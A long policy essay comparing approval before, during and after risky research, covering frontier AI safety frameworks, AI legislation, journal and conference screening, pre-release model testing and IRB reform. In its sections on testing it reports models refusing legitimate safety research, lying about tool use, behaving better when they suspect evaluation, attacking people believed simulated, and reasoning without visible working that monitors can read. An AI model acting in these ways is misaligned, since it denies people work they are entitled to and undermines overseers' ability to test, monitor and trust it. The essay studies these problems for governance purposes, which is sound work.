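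Several revisions followed. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that can elect some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it approves the reviewers. Version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, refined the rules for updates between scheduled reports when a particular model's risks change. So the policy still has triggers, but they now lead mainly to a new assessment, whereas they used to lead to a requirement.

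Critics objected most to the change in the commitment to pause. Under the original policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. *Time* magazine reported in February 2026 that the new version commits it to delay development only if its leaders both consider it ahead in the AI race and see a significant risk of catastrophe. In April Anthropic clarified that it can still choose to pause when the policy doesn't require it. Any company can choose to pause, but the old promise was valuable because it took the decision away from managers who would be under pressure to carry on.

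Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* that he found the change understandable but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. This is the usual weakness of reviewing on a fixed schedule. Each report can describe a little more risk than the last, and a reader who accepted one will find it awkward to object to the next.

Anthropic's uncertainty about the thresholds doesn't justify replacing its duty to pause with a weaker promise to report regularly. The company can reasonably reply that a trigger is a poor safeguard if nobody can tell whether it has been met, and that regular reports at least oblige it to write down what it doesn't know. But it could have kept the duty to pause and required itself to stop unless it could show that a model was below the threshold.

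### OpenAI's rules for the training stage

OpenAI came close to that approach in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and the more severe Critical. The company won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

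On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company slowed the model's release because it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on August 18 that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones. A serious incident during testing that summer had added to the urgency.

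A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause and argued that it should last long enough to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom thought that the length and strength of such efforts would depend partly on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model behaves as intended.

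OpenAI then began to turn the August decisions into a routine by using safety cases, an idea from other industries. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop.

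OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It doubts that the arguments can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. A safety case for training is also harder to write than one for release, because it has to cover a model that will change during the run.

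The guidelines let any one of several senior leaders veto a run, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. After the training team has written its safety case, someone from another team writes a dissent report on weaknesses in the argument, with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it. The senior leaders, who include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case.

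OpenAI recommends that a run stop automatically, without a meeting, if nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time. It also recommends having a plan ready to halt all affected runs when somebody finds a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw. The company was reportedly still putting these recommendations into effect internally.

This procedure avoids much of the trouble that Anthropic had with thresholds. The run can't continue until the team has argued that the model is safe enough, so nobody has to show that it is dangerous. Any one unconvinced reviewer can stop the run, which matters because the head of safety could lose every majority vote.

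However, employees hold all the vetoes and write the dissent. They may be excellent judges of the evidence, but they work for a company that wants the model finished, while the members of a data monitoring committee work elsewhere, at hospitals and universities. The guidelines give internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, access to the safety cases, which would make it harder to approve a weak argument.

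OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into three phases: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The research phase focuses on containing the model. Before and during internal use, the focus shifts to testing alignment and monitoring the model's behavior. External deployment adds protection against misuse by the public. Treating internal deployment as a separate phase improves on policies that put their main checkpoint at public release.

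### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind has also moved away from fixed intervals. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, calls for regular evaluations of its most powerful models but doesn't tie them to a particular increase in compute. Each set of tests has an alert threshold, which a model is supposed to reach before it gets to what the company calls a critical capability level. Like Anthropic's sixfold margin, the threshold is meant to give enough warning that the model won't reach the critical level before the next test.

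When a model reaches a critical level, Google reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public. The 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research, on the grounds that such models can be dangerous inside the company. Google's own governance bodies make the decision. The review comes later than under OpenAI's September guidelines, because a training run can continue without a safety case until Google wants to use the model widely.

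### What European and Californian law require before release

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore be due before training ends, and sometimes before it starts.

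Developers can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Those who sign it agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, defined for instance by time, training compute or stage of development. They must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the European market, and may not go ahead if they find the risk unacceptable. They also send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, normally before release, but the office doesn't have to approve it first.

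The rules call for regular review of the reports afterwards. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or if new integrations raise the risk. Much like the Common Rule, this combines scheduled reviews with reviews prompted by specific changes.

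California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks. It must also publish a framework that explains how it accounts for risk when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and it must review that framework every year.

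The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, the same deadline the federal policy sets for a virologist. The virologist also has to stop working, but SB 53 has no general rule that a developer must halt a training run.

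On May 28, 2026, OpenAI explained how it meets both sets of rules. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. The legal processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover externally deployed models. They extend to internal deployment only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. The company paying for a training run still mostly decides whether to stop it partway through.

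## The case for review before release

Once the work is finished, a reviewer can examine its results. The reviewer can see whether an altered virus spread between laboratory animals, and testers can check whether a trained AI model breaks into a practice computer network. A funder reading the proposals for these projects could only guess.

Reviewers who can see a project's results should make fewer mistakes than reviewers who see only its proposal. Suppose that five of every 1,000 projects would produce something dangerous. A panel that reads proposals catches four of them, but it also objects to 10 percent of the harmless projects, so it stops about 100 of those. If reviewers of finished work object to only 1 percent of the harmless projects, they stop about ten. The numbers are invented, but anyone looking for rare dangers risks stopping many more harmless projects than dangerous ones.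 Many alarming proposals also come to nothing in the laboratory, and reviewers of finished work never have to rule on those.

The argument is strongest for misuse, because most misuse happens after release, and a reviewer who controls the release can act before then. Late reviewers may also be able to withhold a single table or one feature of a model and release the rest.

### How journals screen for misuse

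In January 2003, a little over a year after the anthrax mailings, a group of journal editors met in Washington with scientists and government officials. Their joint *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*, which *Science*, *Nature* and other journals printed that February, accepted that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper would do more harm than good. It said that the authors should then modify the paper, or the journal should not publish it. The editors also insisted that papers contain enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work, and attackers would often want the same detail.

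An editor with a worrying manuscript has roughly four options.

The first option is to publish in full. In 2005, *Science* had already accepted a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus when the US health department asked its new biosecurity advisory board to review it. The board unanimously supported publication, and the authors added a passage on the purpose and safety of the work. The same year, the department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* to withhold a mathematical study of a terrorist attack on the milk supply. The journal delayed the paper for some weeks, then published it.

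The editor can instead redact the hazardous details. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery of an apparently new type of botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence, because no available antitoxin seemed to work against it. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, and the sequence is now public. The mistaken fear did little harm, because authors can publish a missing detail later.

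Restricting the sensitive part to vetted readers is hard to arrange, partly for legal reasons. The last option is to reject the paper, but the authors can then submit it to another journal or post it online.

Editors have rarely used the stronger options. The American Society for Microbiology, which began special screening early, received nearly 14,000 manuscripts for its journals in 2002. Staff gave 313 of them extra scrutiny because they dealt with agents on the government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and only two went on to the society's full publications board. These low numbers could mean that late review seldom stops harmless work, or that it misses most of the dangerous work. Many journals had no screening system. *Dual-Use Review Policies of Biomedical Research Journals* (Resnik, Barner and Dinse, 2011) reported that fewer than 8 percent of the 155 biomedical journals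 that replied to its survey had a written policy.

Large publishers now review hazards more consistently. Nature Portfolio journals, for example, have life-science authors state on a form whether their work could endanger public health, national security, crops, livestock or ecosystems. Editors can then consult security specialists before they decide whether to publish. The form depends on the author's honesty, much like the attestation that US funders now require at the proposal stage, but the editor can check it against the whole paper.

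It is hard to tell whether any of this has prevented an attack. The National Academies noted in 2017 that there had been no public reports of serious biosecurity incidents in the United States since 2001. Good screening could explain that, but it may also be that few people wanted to use journal articles to make weapons.

### What the law lets a government restrict

A private journal may refuse any paper, but the US government has much less freedom to block publication. Courts presume that an order forbidding publication violates the First Amendment, and the government failed to overcome that presumption when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971. It did briefly block a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. That case relied on a statute that makes certain nuclear information secret from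 the moment someone creates it, and biology has no equivalent statute.

US policy prefers classification, but classification has limits too. The executive order on classified information bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security, and they can generally classify only information the government owns, produces or controls. An official who first learns about a privately funded experiment from a finished manuscript may therefore be unable to classify the work.

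Export controls can work against a researcher who wants to be careful. They exempt fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If the researcher accepts limits on publication for security reasons, the work may lose the exemption, and sending the withheld details to a foreign colleague may then require a licence. Officials faced this problem during the bird flu dispute of 2011–12, when they looked for a way to give the full papers only to people who needed them. In practice, then, government influence over release comes mostly from conditions that researchers accepted earlier, when they took the funding.

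### Ethics review at AI conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, so a conference committee is in about the same position as a journal editor. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society. Technical reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and specialist ethics reviewers then read it if it was otherwise good enough to accept.

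NeurIPS 2020 received about 9,500 submissions. In *What we learned from NeurIPS 2020 reviewing process*, the programme chairs, Lin, Balcan, Hadsell and Ranzato (2020), reported that 13 papers went to ethics reviewers and that the conference rejected four on ethical grounds. Ethics review therefore stopped very few papers, although a rejection from NeurIPS matters to a researcher's career.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) studied a sample of the statements and found that they discussed bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied widely in how specific they were and how sure they sounded. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance about what the conference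 expected. By then NeurIPS had replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

Stanford's review of grant applicants asked questions similar to those in conference review, but it did so before funding arrived, which gave researchers a chance to change the project. By the time a conference reviews a paper, the experiments are over, and the paragraph about ethics is the easiest part for an author to change.

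### What testers do before a model's release

Testers of a finished AI model have an advantage over both kinds of committee, because they can work with the model directly instead of relying on a paper about it. The developer usually publishes the test results in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 covers biological threats, dangerous autonomy, hacking, safeguards and attempts by outsiders to hijack the model through text it reads.

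Most of these tests are of three kinds. Capability tests measure the most dangerous things the model can do, such as how far it gets with a difficult hacking task. In safeguard tests, people try to get past the filters and refusals meant to stop misuse. Alignment tests check for harmful conduct that nobody requested, such as deceiving a user. For this third kind, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mix of fixed tests, monitoring, and audits in which someone tries to make the model misbehave.

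*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail an alignment test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The test checked whether a model would sabotage research meant to make AI safer. The researchers told each model that it was a research assistant inside an AI company and gave it tasks such as producing training data to change another model's values. A second AI model played the users and supplied the results of every command. Software flagged possible sabotage, and people read a selection of the flagged transcripts.

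Tests of four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, found no sabotage. However, that version and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research they considered inappropriate, which a company planning to use them as researchers would want to know.

Company staff do most pre-release testing, and outsiders add to it by invitation. METR contributed a report on Mythos 5.2's capabilities, and government institutes run their own tests. In a newer arrangement, outsiders inspect the company's tests. Transluce, an independent research group, will send staff to OpenAI's offices for six weeks to review how well its alignment evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. All of these people have to keep up with a release schedule, and Axios' *The people testing AI for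 danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that fast development and the cost of computing were putting pressure on them.

### The US testing agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated those to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

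*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, describes new agreements that let CAISI evaluate models before public release, test them again afterward and carry out related research. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see a model's underlying ability without having to get around its filters. Experts from other parts of government may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. Classified testing is useful because a realistic test of whether a model can help with a weapon may require knowledge that a company's own staff are not allowed to have.

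CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI found vulnerabilities that the companies later patched, according to Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026). This is decent evidence that outside testers find problems that insiders miss.

NIST speaks of "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay or refuse a release. So CAISI supplies evidence for a hazard review, while the company still decides whether to release the model. Even this arrangement worried Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who warned that oversight before release could slow innovation to the pace of the federal government. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wanted reviews to take a few days or a few weeks. Forbes argued that Congress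 should define which models and risks the tests cover and set deadlines, which would also make the system less dependent on whoever is president.

### Replaying old conversations to a new model

Most pre-release tests use difficult or artificial prompts. They can show that a model is able to misbehave, but they give little idea of how often it will. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is an attempt to measure that. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

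1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, after removing information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Use another AI model to count each known kind, and treat its rate as a forecast.
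5. After release, run the same count on real conversations and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying about tool use. They finalised these forecasts before looking at the real rates, but used a correction to the method that they had made after the model's release. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

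They compared the results with two alternatives. One was Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had caused trouble before. The other was the assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one.

| What they compared | Deployment Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a rate would rise or fall, where it changed by at least 1.5 times | Right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) | Challenging Prompts: right in 7 of 13 (54%) |
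| Size of GPT-5.4 rates, forbidden content only | More accurate in 6 of 9 categories | Challenging Prompts |
| Size of GPT-5.4 rates, all categories | More accurate in 11 of 20 | Assuming no change |
| Size of GPT-5.4 rates that changed by at least 1.5 times | More accurate in 8 of 11 | Assuming no change |

The first row is impressive because the older test barely did better than chance. When Williams and colleagues included the categories that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation still got the direction right 84 percent of the time. The third row is disappointing. They had predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, but overall it did not. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to those of its predecessor, which made that assumption hard to beat. The method is more useful when something has changed, and that is also when a reviewer most needs it.

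OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that a typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by a factor of 21. The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had looked something up. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, and estimated that a perfect copy of the real setting would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5. This explanation is plausible, and engineers can work on those differences, but someone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had a forecast far below the real rate.

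Rare disasters are harder to catch in simulation. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a one in ten chance of containing it, while a service that handles a billion would produce it about 100 times. OpenAI puts the method's limit at roughly one in 200,000 messages and says that the method doesn't replace tests aimed at rare, severe harm. Past conversations also contain few attempts to use abilities that no earlier model had.

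The method can work before internal deployment too. Running an untested model on a company's live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate those systems. They replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had access to the original session and a copy of the code, an AI judge could barely tell the imitation from the real thing.

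Outside reviewers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Using it, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted about 64 percent of the time which of two models would behave better. That would tell an outsider something, but probably not enough to challenge OpenAI's own figures.

### When the model suspects a test

The main objection to this testing is that a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. In that case, the results don't reliably show how the finished product behaves in use, and late review loses much of its advantage.

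In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), which reports on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Evaluators reply, first, that a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, where the model meets a warning or a restriction and must decide how to respond. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what the objection predicts. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a false description pushed the results the other way. On this evidence, the problem comes mostly from models guessing, sometimes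 wrongly, what the examiner wants.

peralice (2026) reports a less comforting result in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34 percent of the time. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7 percent. The same line had hardly any effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1. The study took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. The result may also be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the line revealed what the benchmark measured as well as its existence.

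Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states and found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair because a reviewer can't correct for a bias of unknown size and direction.

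The second reply is to make tests harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues partly succeeded. Models could barely distinguish transcripts of ordinary coding tasks in their simulated company from real transcripts, and the best model was right 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The models could still recognise the sabotage tests despite the realistic setting, perhaps because a request to rewrite another model's values is suspicious in itself. Deployment Simulation partly avoids this problem by using real requests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of simulated conversations as tests, against 5.4 percent of real ones and at least 98.9 percent of traditional tests. But real requests seldom involve the high-stakes situations that worry people most, so the most realistic tests tend to cover less serious dangers.

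In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which a model attacked real people during a test while reasoning, on poor grounds, that they were simulated. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model believes that nothing is real.

This advice is sound, but it works only for bad results, which a reviewer can rely on to hold back the model. A good result is much weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested, and a company needs good results to justify a release. Capability tests have a similar asymmetry because a model could hide a skill it has but can't fake one it lacks.

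Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to find out whether it is hiding something. In the same UK AISI research, according to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about six minutes. Deployment Simulation uses written reasoning to detect deception and similar faults. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from their graders in the WildChat experiment, the average error for those faults rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be chance. But they tested only GPT-5-series models, and they expect losing the reasoning to matter more for some kinds of misbehaviour than for others.

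## The case for fewer approvals and more accountability afterwards

An approval requirement delays harmless projects along with dangerous ones, at whatever stage it applies. Some critics would therefore remove most of these requirements. Researchers would begin work and publish without asking permission, and lawsuits, audits, incident reports and penalties would deal with those who cause harm.

Three critics of institutional review boards (IRBs) have developed this view most fully. Carl Schneider, a professor of law and medicine at the University of Michigan, wrote *The Censor's Hand* (2015) and wants to abolish the boards. Zachary Schrag, a historian at George Mason University, wrote *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) and mainly wants them out of the social sciences and humanities. Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer who spent two years on Stanford's IRB, wrote *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023)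 and would keep boards for risky medical research.

Schneider told Inside Higher Ed that the IRB system is "virtually a model of how to regulate badly". Doctors give patients unproven treatments every day without asking a committee, and reporters invade people's privacy without clearing their questions first. "We regulate doctors and journalists as we regulate most people, by punishing wrongdoers," he said. He would treat researchers the same way, with harsher sanctions if current ones are too weak.

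The comparison with doctors is only partly right. A treatment is supposed to help the patient who receives it, whereas a trial can put one patient at risk for the benefit of others. Doctors also need a licence before they treat anyone. In *Research Censorship on Campus*, a review of Schneider's book, Annas says that Schneider objects to what he calls "event licensing", which requires an IRB to approve each study, however well qualified the researcher is.

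### What the critics say is wrong with IRBs

The critics argue that boards rarely prevent harm. According to a review on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Whitney found five people who had died unexpectedly from research in the past 25 years, and no real evidence that such deaths were more common before federal officials tightened enforcement in 1998. *The case against ethics review in the social sciences* (Schrag, 2011) cites Stuart Plattner, who handled human-subjects issues at the National Science Foundation from 1993 to 2006 and never learned of anyone who had been harmed by taking part in anthropological research.

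A working review system would also produce a low death toll. Boards existed before and after 1998, so Whitney's comparison tests only the stricter enforcement. He admits that the subject is "a largely data-free zone" because no national database records which abusive proposals the boards turned down. Schrag compares faith in the boards to crediting a rock for the absence of tigers in an American town. That comparison is fair for anthropology, which had no record of serious abuse before review began, but not for medicine, which did.

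Schrag concedes that the system has occasionally succeeded. Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins told his board that his team would not collect names in a survey of deaths in Iraq, but the survey forms had space for them. The university suspended his right to lead research on human subjects. It could hold him to account because he had filed a protocol, so even a system that relies on punishment may need researchers to write down their plans beforehand.

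The critics also argue that boards restrict inquiry. The anthropologist Scott Atran wanted to interview failed suicide bombers, but a board objected that prisoners could not freely consent and that the interviews might lead to the arrest of other terrorists. Schrag adds that some good research ought to damage its subjects' interests. His examples include the work of a sociologist who saw managers at a Ford factory keep workers on the job beside a colleague's corpse. A board meant to protect participants has little reason to approve a study that would embarrass those managers.

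Board members also have an incentive to be strict. Schrag argues in an interview that the system punishes those who wrongly let research go ahead but seldom questions a refusal (Townsend and Schrag, 2011).

Finally, the critics say review burdens low-risk work the most. Alexander once tried to check whether a questionnaire his hospital already used could identify bipolar disorder. He only had to keep records of what the staff were already doing. His IRB wanted patients to sign consent forms in pen, but the ward allowed them only pencils. After the board demanded 27 changes, he and his three colleagues gave up.

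Drug companies cope with review boards better than small projects do. Whitney wrote in a reply on Astral Codex Ten that a friend who helps develop gene therapies had no real trouble with IRBs, because her organisation has standard procedures that the boards accept. Small projects often have no budget and raise unfamiliar questions. When a board spends time on a questionnaire, it has less time for drug trials, so excessive review of safe studies could make dangerous ones less safe. Critics also complain about inconsistent decisions and deaths from delayed treatments.

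### Rules that have moved in this direction

The critics have had some success. The US government's revised Common Rule, published in 2017 and in general effect since January 2019, no longer counts oral history, journalism or biography as research that needs review. It also exempts more low-risk studies, including brief, harmless experiments in which adults solve puzzles or play a game. Some exempt studies that collect sensitive, identifiable data still need a limited check of their privacy protections.

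The revision ended routine continuing review for most minimal-risk studies. It also ended it for riskier studies once the researchers are only analysing data or collecting results from patients' ordinary care. A board can still require continuing review if it records its reasons.

In IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill* (2017), Schrag said the changes would help scholars whose work now fell outside the rules but would do little for everyone else. Officials had dropped a 2011 proposal to make every institution offer an appeal. He also wanted researchers to decide for themselves whether their projects were exempt. An approving City Journal review of Whitney's book calls the reforms "token". That seems too harsh, since oral historians got nearly everything they had asked for.

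A similar change may come to laboratories. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on August 19, contains a draft biosafety policy that would replace guidelines nearly 50 years old. NIH wants to remove "red tape for low-risk research" and match oversight to risk, with federal, institutional and investigator tiers. But the draft would also extend oversight from genetic engineering to biohazards in general, including unmodified microbes that cause human disease. Some laboratories could therefore face more review than they do now.

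The draft combines lighter review with more attention to accidents. NIH asked for comments on a standard incident report form, and *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, a summary by the research-training organisation CITI Program, mentions a proposed centre to analyse incident data. The comment period closed on October 19, and the policy would apply six months after NIH publishes a final version, so it cannot take effect before the spring of 2027.

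Incident reporting and punishment are the two main tools of accountability afterwards, but they can conflict, because people who fear punishment may not report incidents. US aviation officials therefore generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system. A laboratory or AI policy that relied on reports would probably need a similar waiver, which would mean giving up some of the punishment Schneider wants.

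### Liability in place of approval for AI

Jason Crawford's Roots of Progress essay *Who regulates the regulators?* extends the argument from IRBs to approval systems in general. Crawford describes a ratchet in which a government sets up an approval process after one disaster and makes it stricter after the next. Regulators are blamed when something goes wrong but not for delaying benefits, so they have little reason to loosen the rules again.

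Crawford's main example of an alternative is factory safety in the early twentieth century. New laws made it easier for injured workers and their families to get compensation, which gave employers a financial reason to prevent accidents. He credits this approach with cutting injury rates by around 90 percent. He has also discussed liability for AI, pointing to the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make developers pay for certain harms even if they had not been careless, and to increase the damages when danger signs such as deception had contributed. Crawford does not claim that liability solves everything.

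Alexander argues that IRBs would be hard to copy for AI because their power over medicine comes largely from federal funding, journals and drug approval, and an AI company can do without all three. A liability law would apply to the company regardless of who paid for its research. California's SB 53 already leans towards accountability afterwards, since it requires incident reports but not official approval.

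The factory example supports AI liability less than it first appears to. Factory accidents were frequent, the victims knew who employed them, and most employers could pay for an injured hand. A catastrophe caused by an AI model might be rare, hard to trace to the responsible party, and too large for that party to pay for.

### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identifies four conditions that determine whether approval beforehand or accountability afterwards is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay for the harm, whether they would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

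Liability works better when the people doing the work understand its risks better than an official would, because they can choose the right precautions themselves. A sociologist planning a survey usually knows more about the respondents than the board does. The chair of the board that blocked Atran specialised in subjects such as window tinting and driving. A virologist knows the laboratory well, but intelligence agencies may know more about who would misuse the results. An AI developer knows far more about its training run than any agency does, but judging the danger sometimes requires classified knowledge of weapons.

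Liability gives people too little reason to be careful if they could cause more harm than they can pay for. A university could almost always pay for the harm caused by a survey, but it might not be able to pay for the harm caused by a pathogen experiment. Suppose a laboratory with $50 million in assets has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the laboratory can lose only what it has, so its expected payment is at most $5,000 a year. Liability gives it no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk.

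A leading AI company could pay for much larger accidents, but its assets are also limited. US agencies commonly value a life at more than $10 million when weighing the costs of safety rules. By that measure, a disaster that killed a million people would cost over $10 trillion.

**The chance of a lawsuit.** Liability also fails if victims cannot identify who harmed them, cannot prove it or have too little at stake to sue. If victims of the laboratory accident had only an even chance of winning, its expected payment would fall to $2,500. In general, the expected payment is

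p × q × min(H, A),

where p is the chance of an accident, q is the chance that the victims win, H is the harm and A is the laboratory's assets. The expected harm to society is p × H.

People who answer a survey know who asked the questions. Few lawyers would take a case about embarrassment, but a university could still investigate their complaints. The victims of an escaped virus might never learn where it came from, as the long dispute over the origin of COVID-19 suggests. An AI company's records could link its model to an attack, but the company would argue that the attacker was to blame.

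A lawsuit can fail even when the victim is known. Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards*, a reply to Schneider, describes the case of Dan Markingson, who killed himself in 2004 while enrolled in an antipsychotic drug trial at the University of Minnesota. His mother had warned the researchers about his condition. An IRB had approved the trial, so prior review had not protected him. His mother sued, but a judge dismissed her claims against the university because it had legal immunity.

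**Running costs.** Courts become involved only after someone claims harm, while an approval system has to deal with every project. This favours liability for surveys, which are numerous and seldom hurt anyone. Few laboratories do gain-of-function work and few companies train frontier models, so reviewing all of them is more manageable. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* argues that liability can be cheaper for very unlikely events, but that regulation is better when companies are too poor to pay for the harm. A pandemic from a laboratory would be very unlikely, but the laboratory would also be unable to pay for it. In the example above, that inability to pay removes at least 99.5 percent of the laboratory's incentive to take care, a loss that is hard to justify by savings on paperwork.

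Shavell's conditions therefore support Schrag's position on surveys and count heavily against relying on lawsuits for pathogen experiments. The conditions conflict for a frontier training run, because the company knows most about the risk but could not pay for the worst outcomes. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone.

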